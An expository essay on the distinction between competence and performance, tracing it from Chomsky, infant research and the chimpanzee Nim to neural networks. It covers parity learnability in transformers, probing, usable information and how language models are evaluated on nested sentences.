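# Performance and competence in neural networks: whether a model can use a cue its training did not require

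## Cues, training, and the difference between competence and performance

Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is the capacity behind it. Linguists introduced the distinction in the 1960s to describe speakers of a language. Psychologists then applied it to infants and animals, and researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks. The distinction matters for networks because a trained network often does not use information in its input, and that failure alone does not show whether the network could have used it.

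When a picture combines the outline of a cat with the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant, people see a cat with strange skin, but many image networks output "elephant" (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). The outline is part of the network's input, so there are two possible explanations. A network of this design may be unable to assemble an outline from pixels and base an answer on it. Or it may be able to, but its training never required it to use shape because skin and fur were enough to tell the animals apart in the training photographs. Both explanations fit the answer "elephant" equally well, but the first problem would require a new design to fix, while the second would require new training pictures.

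### What training changes

A cue is a property of the input that carries information about the right answer. Outline and skin texture are both cues to which animal a picture shows. The size of an object in an image is a cue to its distance, and the pitch of a voice is a cue to who is speaking. Cues often occur together. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline appears with its fur, and either one is enough to identify the animal.

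A network receives its input as a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by factors called weights, adds up the products and outputs a simple function of the sum. A large network has billions of weights. Before training, the designers fix the architecture, which includes the number of layers, the connections between units and the format of the input. One architecture allows a vast number of possible networks, one for each setting of the weights. A trained model is the network with the weights at which a particular training run stopped.

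Training requires a training set, which is a collection of inputs together with their right answers, and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the right ones. If f(x; w) stands for the network's output on input x with weights w, and y for the right answer, the loss over n examples is typically an average:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so that w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. A weight stays the same if moving it slightly would not change the loss. The procedure has no separate instruction to use every cue in the input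 or to prefer the cues a person would prefer.

Suppose a toy network receives only two numbers, s for the outline and t for the skin, each +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. It computes a·s + b·t, where a and b are its weights, and outputs "cat" when the sum is positive. In every training photograph the outline and the skin agree, so s equals t and the sum is (a + b)·s. The training loss therefore depends only on a + b. The settings a = 2, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 2 have the same loss and give the same output for every training photograph. They give different outputs for the cat in elephant skin, where s = +1 and t = −1. The first setting yields "cat" and the second "elephant".

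This architecture is small enough that anyone can see it is able to use the outline, whatever a particular training run taught it to do. A real network has millions of weights, so an observer can't tell by looking and has to infer what the network is able to do from its behaviour, which may reveal only part of that ability. Linguists faced the same problem long before image networks existed.

### Chomsky's distinction

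In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the source of the modern terms, Noam Chomsky defined competence as the speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction, shifts of interest and errors. Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and sentences that change plan halfway through. Chomsky remarks that the linguist and the child learning the language both have to work out from such speech the rules that the speaker has mastered.

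Slips of the tongue are the simplest case of performance falling short of competence. Firestone gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim", but something interfered as they spoke.

A more instructive case is a grammatical sentence that listeners cannot follow. One of Chomsky's examples is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is a friend ...". The students recognized a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and the man is the speaker's friend. Each relative clause is ordinary, but one is nested inside the other, so a listener must remember all three nouns and then match the verbs to them in reverse order. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" has just as many clauses but is easy to follow, because the listener can finish with each noun before the next one comes. Chomsky relates this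 difference to a mathematical result that a device with limited memory can process chains like the second sentence of any length, but sufficiently deep nesting exceeds its memory.

Chomsky attributes the listener's difficulty to memory rather than grammar. He argues that no one could rewrite the rules of English to exclude only the unmanageable sentences, because the same rules also build the easy ones. He therefore distinguishes grammatical sentences from acceptable ones. A sentence is grammatical if the rules generate it, which is a matter of competence, and acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once, without pencil and paper, which is a matter of performance. A listener who fails with the nested sentence by ear can work it out on paper, and that success is evidence that they had the knowledge all along. No such aid would help the English speaker in another of Firestone's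 examples, who hears a Mandarin sentence but knows no Mandarin.

Competence in this sense can never be observed directly. Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a complete practical test even for whether a sentence is grammatical. The claim that a system has a competence is a hypothesis that explains its pattern of successes and failures. Anyone who makes that claim must also explain what interfered when the system failed, because otherwise no failure could count against it.

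### Infants and a chimpanzee

Developmental psychologists used the distinction between competence and performance to design experiments. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to mind that they fall, and peek-a-boo seems to surprise them, as if a covered face had ceased to exist. In 1954, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that young infants do not understand that hidden objects continue to exist. But holding on to a toy, or pulling away a cloth to look for one, takes motor control that young infants lack, so their failures may reflect poor coordination rather than a lack of understanding.

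Researchers addressed this problem with a test that requires infants only to look. They show an infant two events, one possible and one physically impossible, and time how long the infant looks at each. With suitable controls, reliably longer looking at the impossible event suggests that the infant expected something else. In *Object permanence in five month old infants*, a screen swung towards a box that it had hidden from view. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen passed through the place where the box stood than when it stopped against the box. Results with the box beside the screen, instead of behind it, supported the same interpretation. Infants also look longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone concludes that they "knew about gravity all along" and had merely failed to show it.

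An infant who fails a test may not yet have learned the relevant cue. Researchers at Baillargeon's infant laboratory at the University of Illinois think it likely that three-month-olds have already learned that things fall when released, because they have watched it happen many times, and that what infants learn at what age depends on the data available to them. For example, when an L-shaped box rests partly on a platform, younger infants expect it to stay up as long as at least half of its bottom surface is on the platform. Only at about twelve and a half months do they begin to consider which part is heavier. A nine-month-old who misjudges the box does not have knowledge of weight distribution that an easier test would reveal. The infant can see the cue but has not yet learned that it helps predict whether the box will fall.

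Researchers also still dispute whether infants look longer because of expectations about physical events or because of simpler features of the display, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (2024). In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood and colleagues turned the looking experiments on solidity and support into tasks where children had to search for the object. Two-year-olds failed to show the knowledge that infants a few months old seem to show by looking. Either searching makes extra demands that hide what the children know, or looking requires less knowledge than researchers credited to infants in the early experiments. The two tests lead to different conclusions about competence, and further experiments are needed to decide which one is misleading.

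Removing an obstacle can also confirm an inability. Earlier attempts to teach chimpanzees spoken language had failed, but chimpanzees cannot articulate many of the sounds of speech, and Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) noted in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* that this alone might explain the failures. So they taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language, which requires no voice. From the age of two weeks, Nim lived with human families and teachers who signed to him and to each other. He acquired 125 signs, counting only those that three observers had reported independently and that he had produced unprompted on five successive days. Over about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs.

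At first, Nim's sign combinations looked like grammar. "More" tended to come before the thing he wanted, and verbs came before "me". He used too many different combinations to have learned them by rote, and simple habits about which sign goes first did not predict the pattern. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* (Columbia University Press), Terrace recalls submitting an article to *Science* claiming that a chimpanzee could create a sentence.

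Closer analysis refuted the claim. The average length of Nim's utterances did not grow over nineteen months, whereas children who started from a similar length all progressed. His longer combinations were mostly repetitive. "Play me" became "play me Nim", and his longest utterance, at sixteen signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Terrace and colleagues then reviewed three and a half hours of videotape. Of the utterances in which Nim followed a teacher, 39 percent contained only signs that the teacher had just made, compared with 18 percent for children at a comparable stage. He added something new to the teacher's signs in about 7 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the children. Neither the teachers nor the fluent signers who had observed Nim had noticed how much he copied. Terrace told Columbia Magazine that they had all been watching the chimpanzee and not the teacher.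 In a series of photographs of Nim signing "me hug cat", the teacher signs "you" during his "me" and "who?" during his "cat".

Nim failed even though he did not have to speak, so the case for a real inability is much stronger than it was when chimpanzees had only failed to speak. It is still not conclusive, because Nim was one animal, and his motivation or the way he was taught may have held him back. Terrace limited his conclusion to "for the moment", and Firestone also leaves open that a more accommodating test might one day succeed. Each fair test rules out one alternative explanation for a failure, but there is no guarantee that testing can rule out all of them.

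### Two errors of inference

Anyone who dismissed chimpanzees' capacity for language because they do not talk would have inferred inability from failure. Terrace made the opposite mistake in his first article, inferring ability from success. Firestone calls the situation that invites the first mistake "competence without performance" and the one that invites the second "performance without competence." *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates them with a student who knows a subject but fails the exam out of nerves, and another who does not know the subject but passes by cheating.

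Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without referring to knowledge, a term that may seem out of place for a machine. They define performance as the degree to which a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Much depends on what counts as "ideal", but the definitions allow experiments to address the question. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on language models that act, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give students the same warning that passing or failing a single test does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

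To guard against a misleading success, the experimenter rules out shortcuts to the right answer, or at least looks for them, as the videotapes allowed Terrace to do. To guard against a misleading failure, the experimenter removes whatever might be blocking the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers take the first precaution almost exclusively, out of a reasonable wish not to read human abilities into machines. A single image network can lead an observer into both errors. Its high score on ordinary photographs may persuade the observer that it recognises the shapes of animals, when fur would have been enough. Its answer to the cat in elephant skin may then persuade the observer that it cannot use shape, which does not follow either.

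Writers on neural networks use "competence" both for what a trained model can do with its current weights and for what its architecture could learn to do with different training. The experiments with infants asked the first kind of question, what a child of a certain age knows now, while the experiment with Nim asked the second, what a chimpanzee could learn from years of patient teaching. Firestone suggests that image networks could have used shape all along, but the evidence is that networks did so after training on different pictures, which changes the weights. When networks fail to learn whether two shapes are the same or different, even from training on that task, Firestone attributes the failure to their architectures. The network that labels the cat an elephant may therefore have an architecture that can use shape but weights that don't allow it to.

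## Four things "the network can use this cue" may mean

"The network can use the outline" may mean that the network would base its answers on the outline under some setting of its weights, or that training could reach such a setting. It may also mean that the outline is present in a trained model's internal activity, or that the model's answers depend on the outline. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a network without the others being true.

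### Four definitions

The use of a cue is *expressible* in an architecture if at least one setting of its weights makes the output depend on the cue as the task requires, even if no training run ever finds that setting.

The use of a cue is *learnable* if a stated training procedure reliably reaches such a setting in a feasible number of steps. The procedure includes the training data, the starting weights, the loss and the rule for updating the weights.

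A cue is *encoded* in a trained model if a specified type of decoder can recover it from the model's internal activity on new inputs. The decoder is usually a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal activity while keeping the model's weights fixed.

A trained model *uses* a cue if its answers shift systematically with what the cue indicates when a researcher changes either the cue in the input or the trace of the cue inside the model. The answers can still be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a traveller who uses a map of Toronto badly, aligning it the wrong way round and reliably getting lost.

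If a trained model uses a cue well, the network can express that use, and training can find weights that achieve it. Some trace of the cue must also exist between input and answer, although a weak probe may miss it. None of these facts implies that a trained model uses the cue well.

### Usable information and the exclusive-or

Whether a cue is encoded depends on the reader's computing power. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, assumes that this power is unlimited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted enemy messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense, the messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from them.

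Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a stated family of predictors, V. Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. A fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit, and full confidence in the right answer costs nothing. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve, or approach, when it receives the input X. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest when it receives no input. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

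I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family must include predictors that ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

The exclusive-or function shows how much the choice of family matters. The input is two independent bits, b₁ and b₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Without the bits, the best prediction gives each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. An unrestricted predictor that sees both bits is always right, so together they carry 1 bit of information about the answer, although either one alone carries none.

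A linear predictor computes a score z = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + c and converts it into a probability that the answer is 1, using the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). To get all four inputs right, the score must be positive for (0,1) and (1,0) and negative for (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores in each pair add up to a₁ + a₂ + 2c, which can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works.

Hedging does not help either. If u is z when the right answer is 1 and −z when it is 0, the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−u)). This function curves upwards, so its average over the four inputs is at least its value at the average of u. Because z has the same total over each pair of inputs, the average of u is zero, where the loss is 1 bit. The best linear predictor therefore does no better with the bits than without them, and its usable information is zero.

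One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a construction from 1986 that counts the ones in the input. For two input bits, b₁ and b₂, hidden unit h₁ outputs 1 if b₁ + b₂ exceeds 0.5, and h₂ outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5. The network answers 1 if h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is positive.

| b₁ | b₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | Answer |
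|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the final score by a large number pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and the loss towards zero, so this family of networks extracts the full bit of information.

The last step is linear in h₁ and h₂, so a linear predictor can extract one bit from the hidden layer but nothing from the input. Processing data can never add Shannon information, but Xu and colleagues point out that it can make information usable, as decryption does. A network can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear code may contain a lot of information about the answer but let a linear predictor extract little of it.

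Measuring usable information can also show that a cue is less clearly encoded than other measures suggest. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether language models that take speech as input encode the intonation that separates a question from a statement. Scores read from the models' internal activity ranked a random question above a random statement 81 to 83 percent of the time, but linear probes extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of usable information out of a possible 1.

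The formula measures neither learnability nor use. Its value is set by the best predictor in the family, whether or not training would find that predictor, and does not depend on what the model does with the information.

### Universal approximation

By the universal approximation theorems, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. When the inputs are bits, a large enough network can compute any function of them exactly. So if size is unlimited, "this kind of network could use the cue" is true of practically every cue in the input.

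But a "large enough" network may be enormous. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) note in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a naive construction grows exponentially with input length. Parity, which extends exclusive-or to n bits, is 1 when the number of ones is odd. A network with one hidden unit for every odd pattern would need about 537 million units for 30 bits, while the counting construction needs only 30. We can therefore infer little about a network of a particular size from a theorem that some network can compute a function.

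Claims about expressibility become informative once they specify the network's size, its number of layers or the format of its input. For example, no choice of weights lets a network recover an object's colour from a greyscale photograph if nothing else in the picture indicates it.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove a less obvious limit for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence, such as words or bits, and its attention layers let each position take a weighted average of information from other positions. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For the parity of n bits, average sensitivity is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer, it can grow only as fast as √n, apart from logarithmic factors. A one-layer transformer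 therefore cannot compute parity at every input length, whatever its weights. Two layers are enough under special assumptions, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity under conditions close to ordinary practice.

### Parity is expressible but hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer for parity by hand. Its first attention layer averages the bits to find the fraction that are ones. The next units mark the position whose number equals the count of ones, and the second attention layer checks whether that position is odd or even. The network was always right on test strings of up to 1,000 bits. Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and the same information about positions, and tried many other settings, but none learned parity. When they slightly changed the one weight in their hand-built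 network that computes the fraction of ones, the loss swung up and down so rapidly that training could hardly have recovered the original weight.

This fragility extends beyond their design. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that when a transformer computes parity on long enough inputs, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its answers. The weight settings that compute parity are isolated points among all possible settings.

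Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Parity solutions became steadily more fragile as the inputs grew longer. Those for easier functions, such as whether most of the bits are ones, were orders of magnitude less fragile and changed little with length. Some runs learned parity, including 39 at a length of 25 bits, so transformers can learn it at moderate lengths. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theorem concerns very long inputs and the shape of the loss rather than the course of training. It helps explain why parity is hard to learn but does not prove that training must fail.

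Training also has trouble when the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. Any two such parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a gradient averaged over many inputs is almost the same whichever one is the target. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) discusses a proof of this result but notes that it does not rule out learning, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the target from gradients on a list of inputs. The training data contain enough information to find the target. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can do so with a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits, according to *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024).

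Parity can be hard to learn even when training doesn't get stuck in a wrong solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different architecture that can express parity and, under a condition on the size of the weights, has no false minima. Even from a half-learned state, there is a path of decreasing loss, but it is so nearly flat at first that progress may be extremely slow.

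Several changes to the procedure, such as using different starting weights, make parity learnable. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer network can efficiently learn the parity of all its input bits if its starting weights are random choices of +1 and −1. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, with everything else the same, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of bits.

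Changing the data can also be enough for a network to learn to use a cue. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn an imbalanced version of parity in a single training step, because the uneven distribution of inputs reveals which bits matter.

A third change is to teach the intermediate steps. If the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, this removed most of the fragility even at about 300 bits. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning through Internalization* that a simplified transformer can learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits from written steps and keep the ability as training removes the steps one at a time. By the end it computes the answer directly, which is computationally hard to learn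 from inputs and answers alone. A claim that a network can't learn a cue is therefore incomplete unless it describes the training.

### Learnable but not encoded

Even if a training procedure can teach a network to use a cue, it may not be possible to decode that cue from the network when other cues are available during training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained five-layer networks on 32-bit inputs. The first 16 bits contained an easy cue that a linear predictor could read, and the other 16 contained a hard cue that required an exclusive-or computation. The hard cue agreed with the right answer 90 percent of the time. When the easy cue was no better than chance, the networks learned to rely on the hard one. But when the easy cue was right 80 percent of the time, they relied mainly on the easy cue, even though it was less reliable.

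Probes of the last hidden layer could read the hard cue reliably only in networks that used it, and non-linear probes did little better. But probes could recover single input bits with about 80 percent accuracy, even from the half of the input that did not help. The layer's activity kept information about the bits that make up the cue, but not the combination of them that predicted the answer. This result applies only to that layer, because the hard cue can always be computed from the input itself.

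A competing cue can even prevent a network from learning another cue at all. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that when shortcuts are present, transformers often fail to learn certain complex non-linear features and never reach the minimum loss. A claim that a cue is learnable must therefore specify which other cues the training data contain.

### Encoded but not used

A model can also encode a cue that has no effect on its answers. Suppose a small network copies an animal's outline into one hidden unit and its skin into another, and the weight from the outline unit to the answer is zero. A probe can recover the outline perfectly, but changing the outline never changes the answer. Yetman makes a similar point about a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though that information plays no part in finding the way.

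In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) looked in real models for cues that the training task did not need. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences 78 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes of models trained on mixed tenses scored at most about two points higher.

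Much of the information about tense probably came from word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) learned in earlier training on other text. In a separate comparison, probes reached only 60 to 63 percent accuracy on models that started with random word vectors. These experiments show that a model may encode a cue that its training did not require, but they do not rule out that tense affected the answers. To test for such an effect, researchers would have to change the tense, or the model's encoding of it, and see whether the answers changed.

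### Reading a cue from an untrained network

Probes can read cues even from networks that have not been trained. Hermann and Lampinen showed AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with random weights, large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Probes using the activity of its last convolutional layer could identify the large letter more than 60 percent of the time, and the small letter more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. In another set of pictures, the probes could identify the colour of an object perfectly.

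By the definition above, the untrained network encodes these cues, because random weights transform the pixels without destroying all the information in them, and the probe learns from labelled examples how to recover some of it. An encoded cue is therefore evidence of what training has taught a network only if the cue is easier to read than it was before training.

Training may even make a cue harder to read from a network. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify pictures by shape, shape became easier to read than in the untrained network, and texture became harder. Peng and Nuchged made the same comparison for emotion in speech. In one set of recordings, probes of one model's trained speech encoder identified the emotion correctly at most 52 percent of the time, less often than probes of a randomly initialised encoder.

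Changing an object's colour will usually alter an untrained network's output a little, even though the network has not learned to connect colours with answers. The definition of use therefore requires answers to shift systematically with what the cue indicates, not just to change.

### A cue that matters only when another is missing

Some models use a cue only when a stronger one is absent. The earlier toy network computes a·s + b·t from the outline s and the skin t. It behaves this way if a = 1, b = 3, and t is 0 when the skin is invisible, as in a silhouette. A cat's outline with elephant skin scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network outputs "elephant". An elephant's outline with the same skin scores −4, which also gives "elephant", so the outline appears unused in this test.

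For silhouettes, however, the score is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, so the network identifies both correctly from the outline alone. A network with a = 0 and b = 2 would give the same answers on all ordinary photographs and all pictures with conflicting cues, but its score would be 0 for every silhouette. Only the silhouettes show that the first network can already use the outline and the second can't.

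Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance on a cue by making the other cue uninformative. In the toy network, that test would miss the outline's effect if the skin remained visible and varied at random, because the answer would match the skin every time. To detect the effect, the researcher would have to remove the skin or look at the score as well as the answer. With cat skin, the score is 4 for a cat's outline and 2 for an elephant's, so the outline affects the score even when it does not change the label.

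A trained network can fail at a task even though it has learned a general method for solving it. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The transformer had formed a general method, but memorised answers interfered with its performance on new problems until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic interference".

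### Evidence for and against each claim

Finding one set of weights that uses the cue shows that its use is expressible, but showing that it is not expressible requires an argument that covers every possible set of weights. Evidence against the other three claims is easier to get, but it applies only to the training procedure, probe or test inputs that the researcher chose.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
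|---|---|---|
| Expressible in an architecture | One setting of the weights, built by hand or found by training, that uses the cue as the task requires | A proof that no setting can do so, for example because the input format removes the cue |
| Learnable by a stated procedure | Repeated training runs that reach such a setting, or a proof that they will | A proof that the procedure fails; repeated failures from different starting weights are strong evidence but not proof |
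| Encoded in a trained model | A stated kind of probe that reads the cue from a stated layer on new inputs; to credit training, it must do better than on an untrained copy | Proof that the best probe of that kind does no better than guessing; a failed probe is only evidence, and a more powerful kind might succeed |
| Used by a trained model | Answers that shift systematically when only the cue, or its internal trace, changes | No such shift on any of the stated inputs, including those where competing cues are absent |

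## Whether competence can be separated from performance in a neural network

### Firestone's argument and its three remedies

Firestone argues from two premises that a network's failure at a task does not by itself show that it lacks the underlying capacity. The first is that a system can fail because of constraints outside its knowledge of the task, as when a listener runs out of memory halfway through a nested sentence. The second is that machines also have such constraints, which differ from ours. People see sharply and in full colour only near the centre of their gaze, while a network may receive the whole picture at one resolution. People can describe a picture in any words they like, while an image network must choose from the labels in its training set.

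A network that fails may still lack the capacity. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure lets us infer that a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with having it. A constraint that someone has only imagined is not yet an equally good explanation. Researchers have to equalise or remove the constraint and test again, and Firestone describes three ways to do so.

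One way to compare people and networks fairly is to give the networks human limits. Adversarial images are pictures altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Some researchers concluded from them that people and networks process images in very different ways. But screens and eyes degrade a picture before the mind can process it, and some alterations are too small for an ordinary display to show. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made images to fool networks that received each picture through a model of the retina. To make those networks classify a cat as a dog, the alteration had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly took it for a dog too.

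Another remedy is to give people a machine's limits. Image networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". They must choose from a fixed list of labels, so they cannot output "grey and black bars on a swirling background". Zhou and Firestone showed people these patterns and had them choose between the network's label and others from the same list, such as "bagel" and "starfish". People chose the network's label more often than chance. Beating chance is a weak standard, but it shows that the labels are not arbitrary.

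The third remedy is to fit the task to each system. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches. This seemed to show a different kind of vision, but the patches had been selected by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the network instead, its accuracy dropped just as sharply. Firestone grants that people and networks still found different parts of the picture informative.

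### Katzir's objection

These remedies all concern a system's input or the answers it is allowed to give. The linguists' distinction depends on a limit inside the speaker. Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, argued in 2023 that language models (networks that assign a probability to each possible next word of a text) have no such limit. Katzir concluded that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault".

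The argument starts from the memory limit that makes nested sentences hard for people. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues, including Katzir (2025), point out that such sentences get harder with each level of nesting and easier when the innermost noun is a pronoun. If English grammar simply banned deep nesting, the sentences would sound wrong in the way that "John ate apple the" does, and their difficulty would have no reason to vary. A shortage of memory explains both this variation and why people often come to understand the sentences when they have more time.

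To separate competence from performance, we need two things that can vary independently, such as a speaker's rules and the memory available for applying them. Pencil and paper give a person more memory without changing the rules. In a language model, the same weights hold whatever rules it has learned and carry out the processing. Its probabilities depend only on its architecture, its weights and the preceding text, so tiredness and distraction can't explain a mistake, and there seems to be no other separate factor that could. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle nested sentences.

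Katzir criticized the proposal that language models are good theories of human language. A theory of human language has to explain why people struggle where they do, and a model without a memory limit does not explain that. This criticism could be right even if some of a model's failures have causes other than missing knowledge.

### More computation with the same weights

Researchers can test whether more time helps a language model. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a transformer does only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, which is too little for many problems that require a sequence of steps. If it writes out intermediate steps, each written word becomes part of its input and allows another round of computation, with no change to the weights.

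The clearest example of computation time varying while the weights stay fixed is a language model built by Geiping and colleagues. It can repeat part of its internal computation as many times as the experimenter chooses, without writing anything. One test sentence described someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model gave "jars" the higher probability, and after more it gave the higher probability to the right answer, "glow sticks".

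In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested whether extra time helps models understand the kind of sentence in Katzir's argument. After a sentence such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", they asked a question about the innermost clause, such as "Who did the student like?" They tested several models with and without "thinking", a phase in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. The table gives results for some of these models. The number in most names is the model's size in billions of weights.

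| Model | Correct without thinking (percent) | Change with thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | 52 | −27 |
| Qwen-8B | 66 | +20 |
| Qwen-14B | 79 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 25 | +61 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 66 | +22 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 0 |

GPT-5's thinking cannot be turned off, so its row compares low with high effort. The researchers prompted each model eight times without thinking but only once with it, so small changes mean little, but the large gains show that more time can help a language model with nested sentences. People answered only 32 percent of these questions correctly, but they saw the sentence one word at a time, for half a second per word, and could not reread it.

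The smallest model did much worse with thinking. Thinking gives a model more time, but it also requires the model to write out useful steps, which is itself a skill. Thinking does not remove every error either. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that reasoning models do better on nested sentences, but that their written reasoning sometimes follows a plausible meaning instead of the one the grammar requires. Katzir's diagnosis may still be right about errors that persist however long the model works.

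A defender of Katzir could reply that a model with room to write is a larger system with its own competence. But the same would be true of a person with pencil and paper, and we took that person's success as evidence of what they already knew.

Some networks also have a limit that resembles a shortage of memory. Recurrent networks, an older design, read one word at a time and carry a fixed-size summary forward. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) report in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* that a very small number of units in one such network tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. With so few units, the network could not handle two long-distance agreements at once. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) concludes that the network's agreement mechanism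 coped with only one level of nesting. The network could apply the rule but ran out of places to store the subjects. Unlike in the human case, researchers can't give the network more storage without changing the network itself.

Researchers can, however, reduce a model's memory. Michael Hahn and others degraded a language model's record of the preceding words and found that the model then reproduced human patterns of difficulty with complex nested sentences. This applies Firestone's first remedy to language and shows that a memory limit can be separate from what the weights have learned.

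### Probabilities and prompted answers

A model's score also depends on how researchers question it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". One is to ask the model which sentence is better English. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. For a model that reads from left to right, the logarithm of a sentence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its words:

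log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. It does not have to understand a question about grammar or report a judgement.

Hu and Levy tested six models on grammar, on plausible sentence endings and on predicting the next word. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled ordinary word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probability comparison. Models also did better when the prompt showed both sentences than when it asked about one sentence at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Katzir had relied partly on asking ChatGPT which of two sentences was better, but Hu and Levy could not check that system because OpenAI did not reveal the probabilities of its chat models.

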